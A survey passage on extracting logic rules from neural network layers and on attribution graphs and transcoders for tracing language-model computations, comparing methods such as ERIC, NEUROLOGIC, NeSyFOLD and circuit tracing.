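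### Are distributed representations to blame?

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tentatively conclude from the results for hidden layers that distributed representations make rule extraction there "impractical if not infeasible". They also acknowledge three limits of the method: it doesn't search all possible rules, it uses only M-of-N rules, and each term is about a single unit with a single threshold.

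Odense and d'Avila Garcez checked their search and rule form on small networks by comparing their program with CORELS, which is slower but guarantees the best list of rules for a given penalty on length. In the first layer of a network that rates cars, CORELS reached 93.4% accuracy at a complexity of 0.124, and the M-of-N search reached 90.3% at 0.131. The M-of-N search therefore made almost 50% more errors, though Odense and d'Avila Garcez call such gaps marginal. In the second layer, the gap was less than one percentage point. CORELS ran out of memory on a DNA network with only 25 hidden units, so the gap for an image classifier is unknown.

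CORELS also starts from thresholds chosen in advance, so the comparison doesn't test whether single units with one threshold make good terms. Odense tested this by replacing each layer's activations with their principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of all the activations. The autoencoder's final layer became much easier to describe, while the final layers of the other networks no longer had accurate rules. Results for the other layers changed little.

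Odense calls this test inconclusive, but it shows that a layer's apparent explainability can depend on the terms used in the rules. As in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, the activations of the linear third layer could take many forms without changing the network's outputs. Whether single units in that layer make good terms therefore depends on training, which is consistent with the difference between the autoencoder and the other two networks.

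Recent work has made single units look more promising. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that individual units can describe a language model's computations with as few terms as learned features can. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most units can be understood individually. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in one language model have one main role. A pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's activation, so describing both sides may take more than the single threshold that Odense and d'Avila Garcez allowed.

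Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known unit in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken it as evidence that units mix unrelated concepts, but according to Cammarata it has a single meaning, because cat faces and car fronts both contain a V-shaped outline. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this defines a single meaning too loosely. Even if Cammarata is right, a unit with a clear meaning could still depend on too many earlier units for a short rule to describe when it activates.

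### Later tests, with and without chains

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) builds a chain of rules for VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. Each term in the rules stands for a filter instead of a single unit. A filter counts as "on" if its total activation across the image is above its average for the training images. ERIC then derives the rules from decision trees.

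Townsend and colleagues trained networks to distinguish three types of road scene. They first extracted rules that mapped a single convolutional layer directly to the network's output. Accuracy and fidelity generally rose from layer 8 to layer 13. These scores differ from Odense and d'Avila Garcez's measure because a rule from layer 8 has to approximate everything the network does after that layer.

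With the best settings, the rules were about ten points less accurate than the networks on average, but the gap varied widely. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the network was 94.7% accurate and its 25 rules were 90.3% accurate. For driveways, forest roads and streets, the network was 90.9% accurate and its rules were 69.6% accurate. Some of the filters had recognisable meanings, and one rule classifies a scene with a crowd and no grass as a street.

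Townsend and colleagues then added rules between the layers, working back from layer 13 to layer 8. Accuracy fell as the chain of rules grew longer, but they still considered it reasonable. The number of conditions grew exponentially, even though they had made the trees stop branching sooner.

In *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of choosing thresholds by training convolutional networks whose hidden units output only −1 or 1. They learned rules for each layer from its recorded inputs and outputs, then chained the rules so that each layer's predictions became the next layer's inputs. The chained rules matched the network better than rules learned by treating the network as a black box. This is evidence that chaining does not fail in general, but these networks were designed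 to suit rules with yes-or-no terms.

D'Avila Garcez later worked on rules for the last convolutional layer alone. In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, d'Avila Garcez and Townsend (2022) note that the M-of-N search can become inefficient for large networks, and build on ERIC instead. Their VGG16 network classified faces as male or female with 93.0% accuracy. Rules with at most three conditions were 87.3% accurate and agreed with the network on 91.1% of the images. Since there are only two answers, these figures imply that the rules repeated about three quarters of the network's mistakes.

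*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) is a closer successor to the layer-by-layer measurements, but it studies a language model, GPT-2 small (2019). Its rules use learned features as terms and predict whether a feature in the output of an attention layer, which combines information from different words, is active. One rule, for example, requires an earlier "If" followed by "then". Around 100 rules described most features well, but features in higher layers needed more rules and were still described less accurately. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all, leaving out weak activations.

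The layer matters less when rules only have to predict a model's final answer. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules from language models trained as classifiers. With at most 16 variables, rules that used only layer 14 matched the model's answers on 83.0% to 89.0% of test inputs in three tasks. Using layers 14 through 23 raised the match by less than two percentage points.

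## NEUROLOGIC and rules over one chosen layer

*From Neural Representations to Interpretable Logic Rules* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NEUROLOGIC, a program that avoids chains of rules like ERIC's by working with a single layer. It turns that layer's most informative units into yes-or-no terms, called predicates, and describes each class by the combinations of predicates that occur in it. This lets it handle ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, but its rules don't explain how the network computed the chosen layer's values.

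### Choosing units and thresholds

NEUROLOGIC builds the predicates for a class in three steps.

1. Find units that stand for the class. In a plain network the program usually looks at the second hidden layer and keeps the units that are above zero for at least 95% of the class's examples. It drops any unit that also passes this test for another class. In an image classifier it goes straight to the output layer, where each class has its own unit.
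2. Find what drives those units. The program goes back one layer and multiplies each unit's activation by its weight to the unit from step 1. It averages the products over the class's examples and keeps the units with the highest averages, for example the top ten.
3. Choose a threshold for each unit from step 2. The program tries evenly spaced values between zero and the unit's average activation for the class, and picks the one with the highest purity.

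Purity is the sum of two shares:

purity(t) = (share of the class's examples with activation ≥ t) + (share of all other examples with activation < t)

A perfect threshold scores 2. The predicate Pⱼ is then true for an input if the activation of unit j is at least tⱼ.

A predicate can have high purity and still be true mostly for images of other classes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes with 100 images each, and 95% of one class's images reach the predicate's threshold, but only 5% of all other images do. The predicate has a purity of 1.9, but it is true for 95 images of the class and 4,995 others. The rules therefore have to combine several predicates.

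To combine them, NEUROLOGIC runs the class's examples through the network and records which patterns of true and false occur. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with four predicates and five inputs from one class:

| Input | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule for the class accepts an input that matches any of the three distinct patterns. Here it simplifies to "P₁ AND P₂ AND (P₃ OR P₄)". The rule rejects an input for which only P₁ and P₂ are true, because that pattern never occurred.

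A class can also lack predicates of its own. Geng and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 12 units to tell three species of iris apart by the size of their petals and sepals. No unit in the second layer stood for the species Versicolor, so the rules recognise it by what is missing:

- IF P₅ AND P₆ AND P₉ THEN Virginica
- IF P₃ AND P₁₀ AND P₁₁ THEN Setosa
- IF none of P₃, P₄, P₈, P₁₀ and P₁₁ THEN Versicolor

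For every species, these rules gave each answer as many times as the network did.

### Digits and photographs

The larger tests used a network for handwritten digits, with four layers of 256 units, and ResNet50, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The table gives averages per class for the predicates and patterns.

| Network | Predicates | Patterns | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, rules |
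|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 18.2 | 1,636.5 | 97.6% | 89.4% |
| ResNet50 | 15 | 236 | 76.1% | 71.3% |

Geng and colleagues also tried DeepRED on the digit network, but it aborted every time.

On digits, the rules give an answer only if an image matches patterns for exactly one digit. Otherwise they list the matches. Geng and colleagues consider this safer than a network that always picks a digit, but it means the rules and the network can agree on at most 91.7% of the test images.

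Both rule sets are too large to read as a whole. The rules for the ten digits contain about 16,000 patterns, with some 300,000 conditions in total. Before merging, the ResNet50 rules have 236 patterns of 15 conditions for each of 1,000 classes, or about 3.5 million conditions, which is more than the roughly two million weights in the final layer they replace. Many of these patterns would merge, as they did in the example with four predicates. The rules' value lies in the individual predicates, if people can work out what they mean.

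### Tying predicates to something recognisable

In a plain network, the predicates usually come from the first hidden layer, where each one is exactly a condition on a weighted sum of the inputs. Such sums are hard to read, so for the irises Geng and colleagues searched for simple ranges of the measurements that satisfy these conditions. This reduced the three conditions for Setosa to one, that the petal is short. The rules using these ranges were 95.8% accurate, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary decision tree. The tree also used petal length to separate Setosa from the others, so in this case analysing the hidden layers gave no insight beyond what a simpler method provides.

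For the digits, Geng and colleagues displayed each unit's weights as an image, and many of the images looked like templates. Two predicates matched the digit 1, one leaning left and the other right, and another pair matched the upper and lower halves of a 5. When they replaced the predicates with a count of how many bright pixels fell on a template, accuracy was 83.4%, so this more readable version was several points less accurate than the one that used hidden units. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn of the same gap in work on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules. Researchers often measure fidelity on hidden concepts, but the explanations users see can be less reliable than that score suggests.

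ResNet50's predicates come from its last hidden layer, many layers after the input pixels. Each activation there is the average of a 7 × 7 map, which shows roughly where in the photograph the unit responds. Geng and colleagues enlarge the map, cover the region of the photograph where its values are highest, and run the network on the photograph again. If the predicate changes from true to false, it depended on that region. A person then looks at such regions from many photographs and names what they have in common.

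This produced readable rules:

- IF nose AND ears AND legs THEN English springer
- IF tyres AND truck body AND truck head THEN garbage truck

The first rule held for all 892 photographs of springers and the second for 779 of 904 photographs of garbage trucks. But these counts include only photographs of the right class, and any breed of dog has a nose, ears and legs. The network can tell a springer from other dogs, so either the units respond to something narrower than their names suggest or the difference lies in units that the rule omits.

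The naming of predicates is also uncertain. Geng and colleagues first describe predicate 1196 as responding to the surroundings in garbage truck photographs, such as the road and roadside buildings, and later as responding to the body of the truck. One description may be a misprint, but the procedure has no check for a person misjudging the regions.

The method can also be applied to transformers, the design behind current language models, because transformer classifiers also commonly end in a single fully connected layer. *NEUROLOGIC*, the ICLR 2026 version of the work, allows rules over any chosen layer and applies them to transformers that classify the sentiment of a text. Words can then take the place of image regions. If deleting "terrible" from a review turns a predicate off, the predicate depends on that word.

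### NeSyFOLD and automatic labels

NeSyFOLD, by Padalkar and colleagues, also produces rules over one layer, but it uses whole filters in the last convolutional layer and labels them without human judgement. It measures a filter's response to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared values in the filter's map. The filter counts as on if this number exceeds 0.6 times its average over the training images plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 8.8. Unlike NEUROLOGIC's thresholds, this one doesn't depend on the class.

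The rule learner FOLD-SE-M then searches for conditions that cover images of one class and few from the others. If a rule covers some images wrongly, the learner treats those images as a new target and learns an exception, which keeps the rules short. A finished rule might read "IF bathtub AND NOT bed AND NOT exception 1 THEN bathroom", with a separate rule defining the exception.

The labels come from photographs in which people have marked which object each pixel belongs to. For the ten images that activate a filter most strongly, the program calculates the share of the highlighted area that each object covers. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the program accepts any object within 0.1 of the top score, the filter's label is "cabinets, door". Because the score is a share of pixels, it favours large objects over small ones such as taps.

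Padalkar and colleagues checked the labels by hand and counted a label as correct for an image if at least one of its concepts was visible in the highlighted area. Labels with more concepts naturally did better on this test, though they are less specific.

The table compares NeSyFOLD with ERIC on scenes and traffic signs. "Sparse" refers to NeSyFOLD on networks retrained with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on a few strongly active filters.

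| Classes | Accuracy, network | Fidelity, ERIC | Fidelity, NeSyFOLD | Fidelity, sparse | Conditions, ERIC | Conditions, NeSyFOLD | Conditions, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scenes | 97% | 89% | 93% | 93% | 52 | 28 | 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 118 | 49 | 16 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 65% | 67% | 70% | 171 | 131 | 30 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 39% | 46% | 49% | 208 | 131 | 65 |
| 43 signs | 98% | 73% | 75% | 85% | 626 | 418 | 99 |

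ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its results from earlier papers, which used different networks. The sparse rules also describe retrained networks, not the originals.

With ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD's rules disagree with the network more often than they agree. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when filters are reduced to on or off, a loss that grows with the number of classes. But the number of classes can't be the only cause, because the rules match the network more often on 43 kinds of traffic sign. The rooms look more alike than the signs, the network classified only 70% of them correctly, and the rules for rooms came from only the tenth of the images on which the network was most confident.

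NEUROLOGIC lost only about five points of accuracy on 1,000 classes. It chooses units and thresholds separately for every class and keeps hundreds of patterns for each, whereas NeSyFOLD described all ten rooms with 131 conditions. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a good part of NEUROLOGIC's advantage probably comes from the length of its rules.

### Mapping networks

The other way to get named terms is to start with named human concepts. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) builds small classifiers that detect these concepts from a network's internal state. *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses such classifiers, called mapping networks, to learn a logical definition of what the main network recognises. Fulde's 2023 review, also titled *Looking Inside the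 Black-Box*, describes the procedure and experiments in detail.

People first label some images with concepts that might be relevant. For each concept, a mapping network learns to predict the label from selected activations of the main network, without changing the main network. A concept is therefore a weighted combination of many units, so it can capture distributed representations, which a threshold on one unit can't. A logic program then searches for a short definition that fits the main network's outputs.

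Ferreira and colleagues tested this on drawings of trains. They trained three networks, each to recognise one type of train, and all were about 99% accurate. The mapping networks covered 11 concepts and learned from 800 labelled images. Only those with at least 90% accuracy went into the definitions, which came out as follows:

- type A: a war train OR an empty train
- type B: (a long freight train) OR (a passenger train that is not empty)
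- type C: a mixed train OR a rural train

The definitions of A and C match the ones Ferreira and colleagues used to label the drawings, but the definition of B is narrower. When they gave the program five random concepts, fidelity dropped sharply, so the method depends on someone guessing the right concepts.

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the mapping networks were needed. They added four signals to the drawings, two at the top and two at the bottom, and trained 50 networks to detect whether any signal was on. In these drawings, a top signal was on exactly when a bottom signal was, so a network could answer correctly using either pair. They first learned definitions from the image labels and the networks' outputs, which amounts to a black-box method with human concepts. This gave the same definition for all 50 networks, "bottom left OR bottom right". With the mapping networks, 42%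 of the definitions used the two bottom signals, 22% used the two top ones, and the rest differed from both.

The black-box method failed because it was given only drawings in which the two pairs agreed. Other inputs, such as a drawing with only a top signal on, would reveal the difference, as with the XOR networks. Mapping networks are more useful where such inputs are hard to make or nobody knows which ones to make.

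Fulde doubts that the method will work as well outside this artificial setting. Real tasks may need more concepts than people can label. Large networks also have too many activations to feed into every mapping network, and Ferreira and colleagues give no rule for selecting them. The choice matters because a concept like "wing" is unlikely to be readable from a first layer that detects lines and curves.

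### Does the network use the predicate?

A term can correlate with a class without affecting the network's answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) argue similarly that when a classifier trained on hidden activations finds information in a layer, this doesn't explain how the model uses it. The same applies to mapping networks. A network that bases its answer on the bottom signals might still encode the state of the top ones in its activations, where a mapping network could detect it. NeSyFOLD has a similar weakness because, like DeepRED, it learns its rules without using the weights.

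NEUROLOGIC has better evidence for its ResNet50 predicates, since each activation times its weight is part of the score for the class. But a large contribution can be irrelevant to the choice of class. For example, a unit that adds 3 to every breed's score doesn't help distinguish springers from other breeds. NEUROLOGIC can also miss a unit that matters. A unit that responds to cocker spaniels and strongly lowers the springer score is normally off in photographs of springers, so its average contribution there is about zero. NEUROLOGIC wouldn't select it for the springer rule, although it may keep the network from classifying cocker spaniels as springers.

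The link between the predicates and the answer is weaker in the digit network, where further layers separate them. Geng and colleagues use the units from step 1 in place of the class's output unit, but those units only have to be on for 95% of that class and for less than 95% of every other class. In the iris network, the two units that stand for Virginica are neither reliably on nor reliably off for Versicolor.

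Covering part of a photograph tests whether a predicate depends on that part, but testing whether the prediction depends on the predicate requires changing the activation. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does this by editing a layer to match chosen concept values and checking whether the prediction changes.

Even a predicate that passes this test would leave the earlier layers unexplained. The rules for ResNet50 can connect a "dog nose" unit to the answer "springer", but they don't describe how the preceding layers detect a nose. DeepRED and xDNN(ASP) were designed to explain those layers, but on networks thousands of times smaller. Geng and colleagues leave this to future work, proposing rules that would trace simpler visual concepts from the shallow layers to the deep ones.

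## Attribution graphs of language models

Circuit tracing also covers the earlier layers, which NEUROLOGIC leaves unexplained. It follows a language model's answer back through all the model's layers to the words of the prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) presented the method in *Circuit Tracing* and tried it on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. The intermediate terms are features, quantities computed from a whole layer. The connection between two features is a number instead of an IF-THEN rule. The features and connections behind one answer form a diagram called an attribution graph.

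### What a transformer adds up

Current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predict the next one. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer updates these numbers by adding its output to them.

There are two kinds of layer. An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, in proportions that the model computes for each prompt. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes one token's list of numbers at a time. It is a small network with a single hidden layer of units, and circuit tracing replaces these units with features.

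Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a unit in layer 3 can directly affect one in layer 15. In a plain feedforward network, the first unit could affect the second only through the layers in between.

### Transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP's units because a single unit in a language model often responds to several apparently unrelated things. Many researchers explain this by superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads concepts across multiple units.

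A transcoder is a much wider layer trained to reproduce what an MLP computes while keeping only a few of its features active at a time. Each feature has an input vector e and an output vector d. If x is the residual stream that enters the MLP, the feature's activation is

a = JumpReLU(e · x)

The dot product e · x multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. JumpReLU leaves this sum unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns 0. Each active feature then adds a × d to the transcoder's output. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

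Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

The first part measures how far the transcoder's output ŷ is from the MLP's output y. The second part penalises active features, with weight λ. Since tanh levels off, a very active feature is penalised hardly more than a moderately active one, so training favours a few strong features over many weak ones. The constant c sets how soon the penalty levels off.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. People interpret a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active and looking at which output tokens it makes more likely.

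Sparse autoencoders also learn features, but they reconstruct a layer's activations from those same activations. They can be used to identify the features present before and after an MLP, but the connections between those features still pass through the MLP's units. A transcoder replaces those units, which makes the connections between its features easy to calculate.

### The connection between two features

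A later feature T computes the dot product of its input vector with the residual stream. The stream is a sum of everything that earlier layers have added, so the dot product is also a sum, with one part for each contributor. An earlier feature S adds its activation times its output vector. Its part is therefore

connection from S to T = a_S × (d_S · e_T)

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, T has the input vector (1, 0.5) and a threshold of 1.5, and three earlier features are active.

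| Earlier feature | Activation | Output vector | Dot product with (1, 0.5) | Connection to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The connections add up to 2, which is above the threshold, so T is active with a value of 2. Q is the most active of the three but has no effect on T, because its output vector is at right angles to T's input vector. Without P, the total would be −1 and T would be inactive.

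The dot product acts like a weight in an ordinary network and is the same for every prompt, but the activation changes. NEUROLOGIC ranks units by a similar product, an activation times a weight.

Attention complicates the calculation. It applies a fixed linear transformation to an earlier token's stream and adds a share of the result to a later token's stream, but the size of the share depends on both streams. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the shares, which means they treat the values the model used on the prompt as constants. If P belongs to an earlier token, the share is 40%, and the transformation swaps the two numbers in the stream, then P's output vector becomes (0.8, 0.6) before the share is applied. Its dot product with (1, 0.5) is 1.1, so the connection is 3 × 0.4 × 1.1 = 1.32. If several routes lead from one feature to another, the method adds their contributions. It also freezes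 the factor by which the model rescales the stream before each layer.

Most of the graphs use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take input at one layer but can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later layer. Each feature has a separate output vector for each of these layers. The method computes a feature's connection to a later feature T by summing the feature's output vectors for all layers before T's and taking the dot product of the sum with T's input vector.

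Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks which country goes with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced this path with features in the first layer. But the original model may build its answer step by step. In this example, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, a process the shorter graph does not contain.

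### Error nodes and pruning

A replacement model uses transcoder features in place of the original model's MLP units. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by using only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's errors in early layers alter the input to later ones and accumulate, as they did when DeepRED merged its rules.

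To build an attribution graph, the method adds a correction after each MLP, equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. The activations and the answer match the original model's exactly, but only because of these corrections. An error node has connections to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so a path traced back from the answer can end there.

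The other nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the method has to prune them. It ignores their signs and rescales them so that the connections into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the connections along it. If a token provides 60% of a feature's input and that feature provides 50% of the answer's input, the path has a strength of 0.3. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all paths from it to the answer, and the method discards nodes and connections with little influence.

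For one prompt about an acronym, four levels of pruning gave these results. Completeness is roughly the share of important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens still in the graph.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Other pruned graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. To make them readable, people group features by hand. In another acronym prompt, the model had to complete the initials of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three features responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the word's initial D mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one term.

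### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the published graphs explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=". The calculation runs along parallel paths.

- The last digits: features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for the pair 6 + 9, which leads to features for "the sum ends in 5".
- The rough size: features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to a feature for "the sum is about 92".

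Features for sums ending in 95 combine the two, and the model answers 95.

The feature for the pair 6 + 9 is necessary for the same reason that XOR needs a hidden layer. Suppose a single feature responded to any two digits whose sum is 5. Before the threshold, its value is one amount for the first digit plus another for the second. The values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same digits appear in the same positions. If the first two values are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs features for particular pairs of digits, and can then connect all the pairs whose sums have the same last digit to one feature.

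Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in the original model. They reversed the sign of a group of features' activations, then measured the change in later features and in the answer. Reversing the "ends in 6" group suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the rough size almost unchanged. The model then answered 98, which ends in 8, like the sum 9 + 9. Reversing the rough-size features for the two numbers suppressed the later features on the rough-size path and left the last digit unchanged.

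These results support the split into two paths more strongly than they support the details. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the 98.

A black-box method could collect the model's answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. If every answer were correct, the results would not distinguish this model from one that adds column by column. Mistakes might give some clues, for example if wrong answers usually had the right last digit. The interventions are much more direct because they disable one path at a time.

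Addition is also an unusually favourable case, since researchers can plot a feature's activation for every possible pair of numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features from ordinary text examples alone, they made many mistakes. For example, they took a feature for the pair 6 + 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5", confusing a condition with its conclusion. Researchers have no complete table for checking the labels of features that represent vaguer things, such as different reasons to refuse a request.

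### How far the graphs match the model

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP's output perfectly and still compute it differently, so each graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The graphs generally predict the results of interventions fairly well over short distances. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences calculated from the graph, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the original model pointed in much the same direction as the predicted ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). Many layers later, the predictions were much worse, especially about the size of the changes.

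The tests of individual graphs were more lenient than this. They usually changed whole groups of features, checked mainly whether later groups became more or less active, and used whichever range of layers had the largest effect. They also froze attention, so they could not detect effects that depend on changes in attention. Still, Trieu and Son report no interventions at all for xDNN(ASP).

In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same team found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One graph failed to explain why the model refused a malware request disguised with scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the cause of the refusal. The text was unlike most of what the transcoder had learned from. Failing on unusual text is a serious weakness for safety work, which often involves such prompts.

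### Attention and inactive features

When attention is frozen, a graph shows what information attention moved between tokens but not why. Sometimes the reason is the whole explanation for a prediction. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, a model will predict "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" before. The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but contains nothing about "Aunt".

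The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to the correct option, but not to any knowledge that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that respond to correct options. Interventions confirmed that these features matter to the answer, but the researchers could only guess how attention uses them. Explaining this would require pairs of features, one for each of the two tokens involved, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Friedman and colleagues' rules for GPT-2, such as "If" followed by "then", use pairs of this kind.

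The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when a question is about something familiar. To explain why the model invents an answer, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but they don't appear in the graph. NEUROLOGIC has the same problem with a unit that affects the springer rule only by being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. This works only if someone already suspects what is missing.

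### Different transcoders, different terms

The terms in a graph depend on the transcoder's training. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. The model had many narrower features for saying "during" in particular contexts, and larger transcoders split them more finely. Grouping the features by hand fixes this splitting for one prompt, but different prompts may need different groups.

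Sparse autoencoders and related tools had already raised similar doubts. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 overview, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results, and features with precise labels responded to much vaguer things.

Ameisen and colleagues reply that interventions test a graph in the original model, whatever terms the graph uses. A successful intervention shows that a feature has the predicted effect, but it doesn't rule out another set of features that would pass equally well. Méloux and colleagues found this ambiguity in small XOR networks, where two different algorithms both passed perfectly.

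Anthropic has since released an open-source program for making the graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe on the Neuronpedia website how researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, replicated and extended the work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", and introduces a tool that turns activations into ordinary text. Such text is easier to read, but a description of one layer's state does not by itself explain how an earlier layer produced it.

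### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, whereas the rules from KT or DeepRED were meant to hold for any input. The dot products between features are the same for every prompt, but they are an unreliable general description of the model because many of the largest ones are meaningless. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, nearly every pair has a nonzero dot product, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

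To filter out interference, they multiply each dot product V by a measure of how active the earlier feature is when the later one is active:

V × (average of a_S × a_T) / (average of a_T)

If V is 5 but the two features are never active together, the score is 0. If V is 1 and the earlier feature always has an activation of 2 when the later one is active, the score is 2. Many more of the game feature's top connections made sense after this correction.

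The score combines information from the weights, as in KT, with recorded activations, as in DeepRED, and it has some of the weaknesses of relying on recordings. Some connections rank highly mainly because their two features are often active together, even though V is tiny. If one feature always keeps another off, the connection between them scores 0, however important it is, because the two are never active at the same time.

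General descriptions have worked best for narrow tasks. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections were easy to interpret. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

Work on the general case continued in 2026. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* is motivated by the goal of reading a network like a computer program, and studies interference in a model small enough to examine closely. In preliminary work for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later features predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. If the result holds up, these connections are useful even without an attribution graph.

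### Units against learned features

Many of these difficulties come from using a second, trained network to supply the terms. The model's own units need no extra training and leave no error nodes. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with units on the 18-layer model and found that the features gave much better results, even after removing the units' weak activations. But they wrote that the other steps of their method would also work with units.

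Arora and colleagues built such a method in 2026. It traces circuits through MLP units using gradients, which measure how much a small change in one activation would alter a later one. They repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, which had used learned features, and got similar results. They also found that units are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, which was for cross-layer transcoders.

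The debate became much more public in October 2026 with Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% or so of unit poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for units that seem to mix concepts. Such a unit usually starts with one pattern and grows related branches during training. One unit that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so an observer who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated.

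The headline figures don't show clearly how much has changed since 2023. In an earlier project of Cammarata's at OpenAI, only 1.7% of the units in the language model GPT-2 XL were judged interpretable, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. In a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL itself, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70%. The model is the same, but the tools are far better and the standard may be different. Cammarata also acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing".

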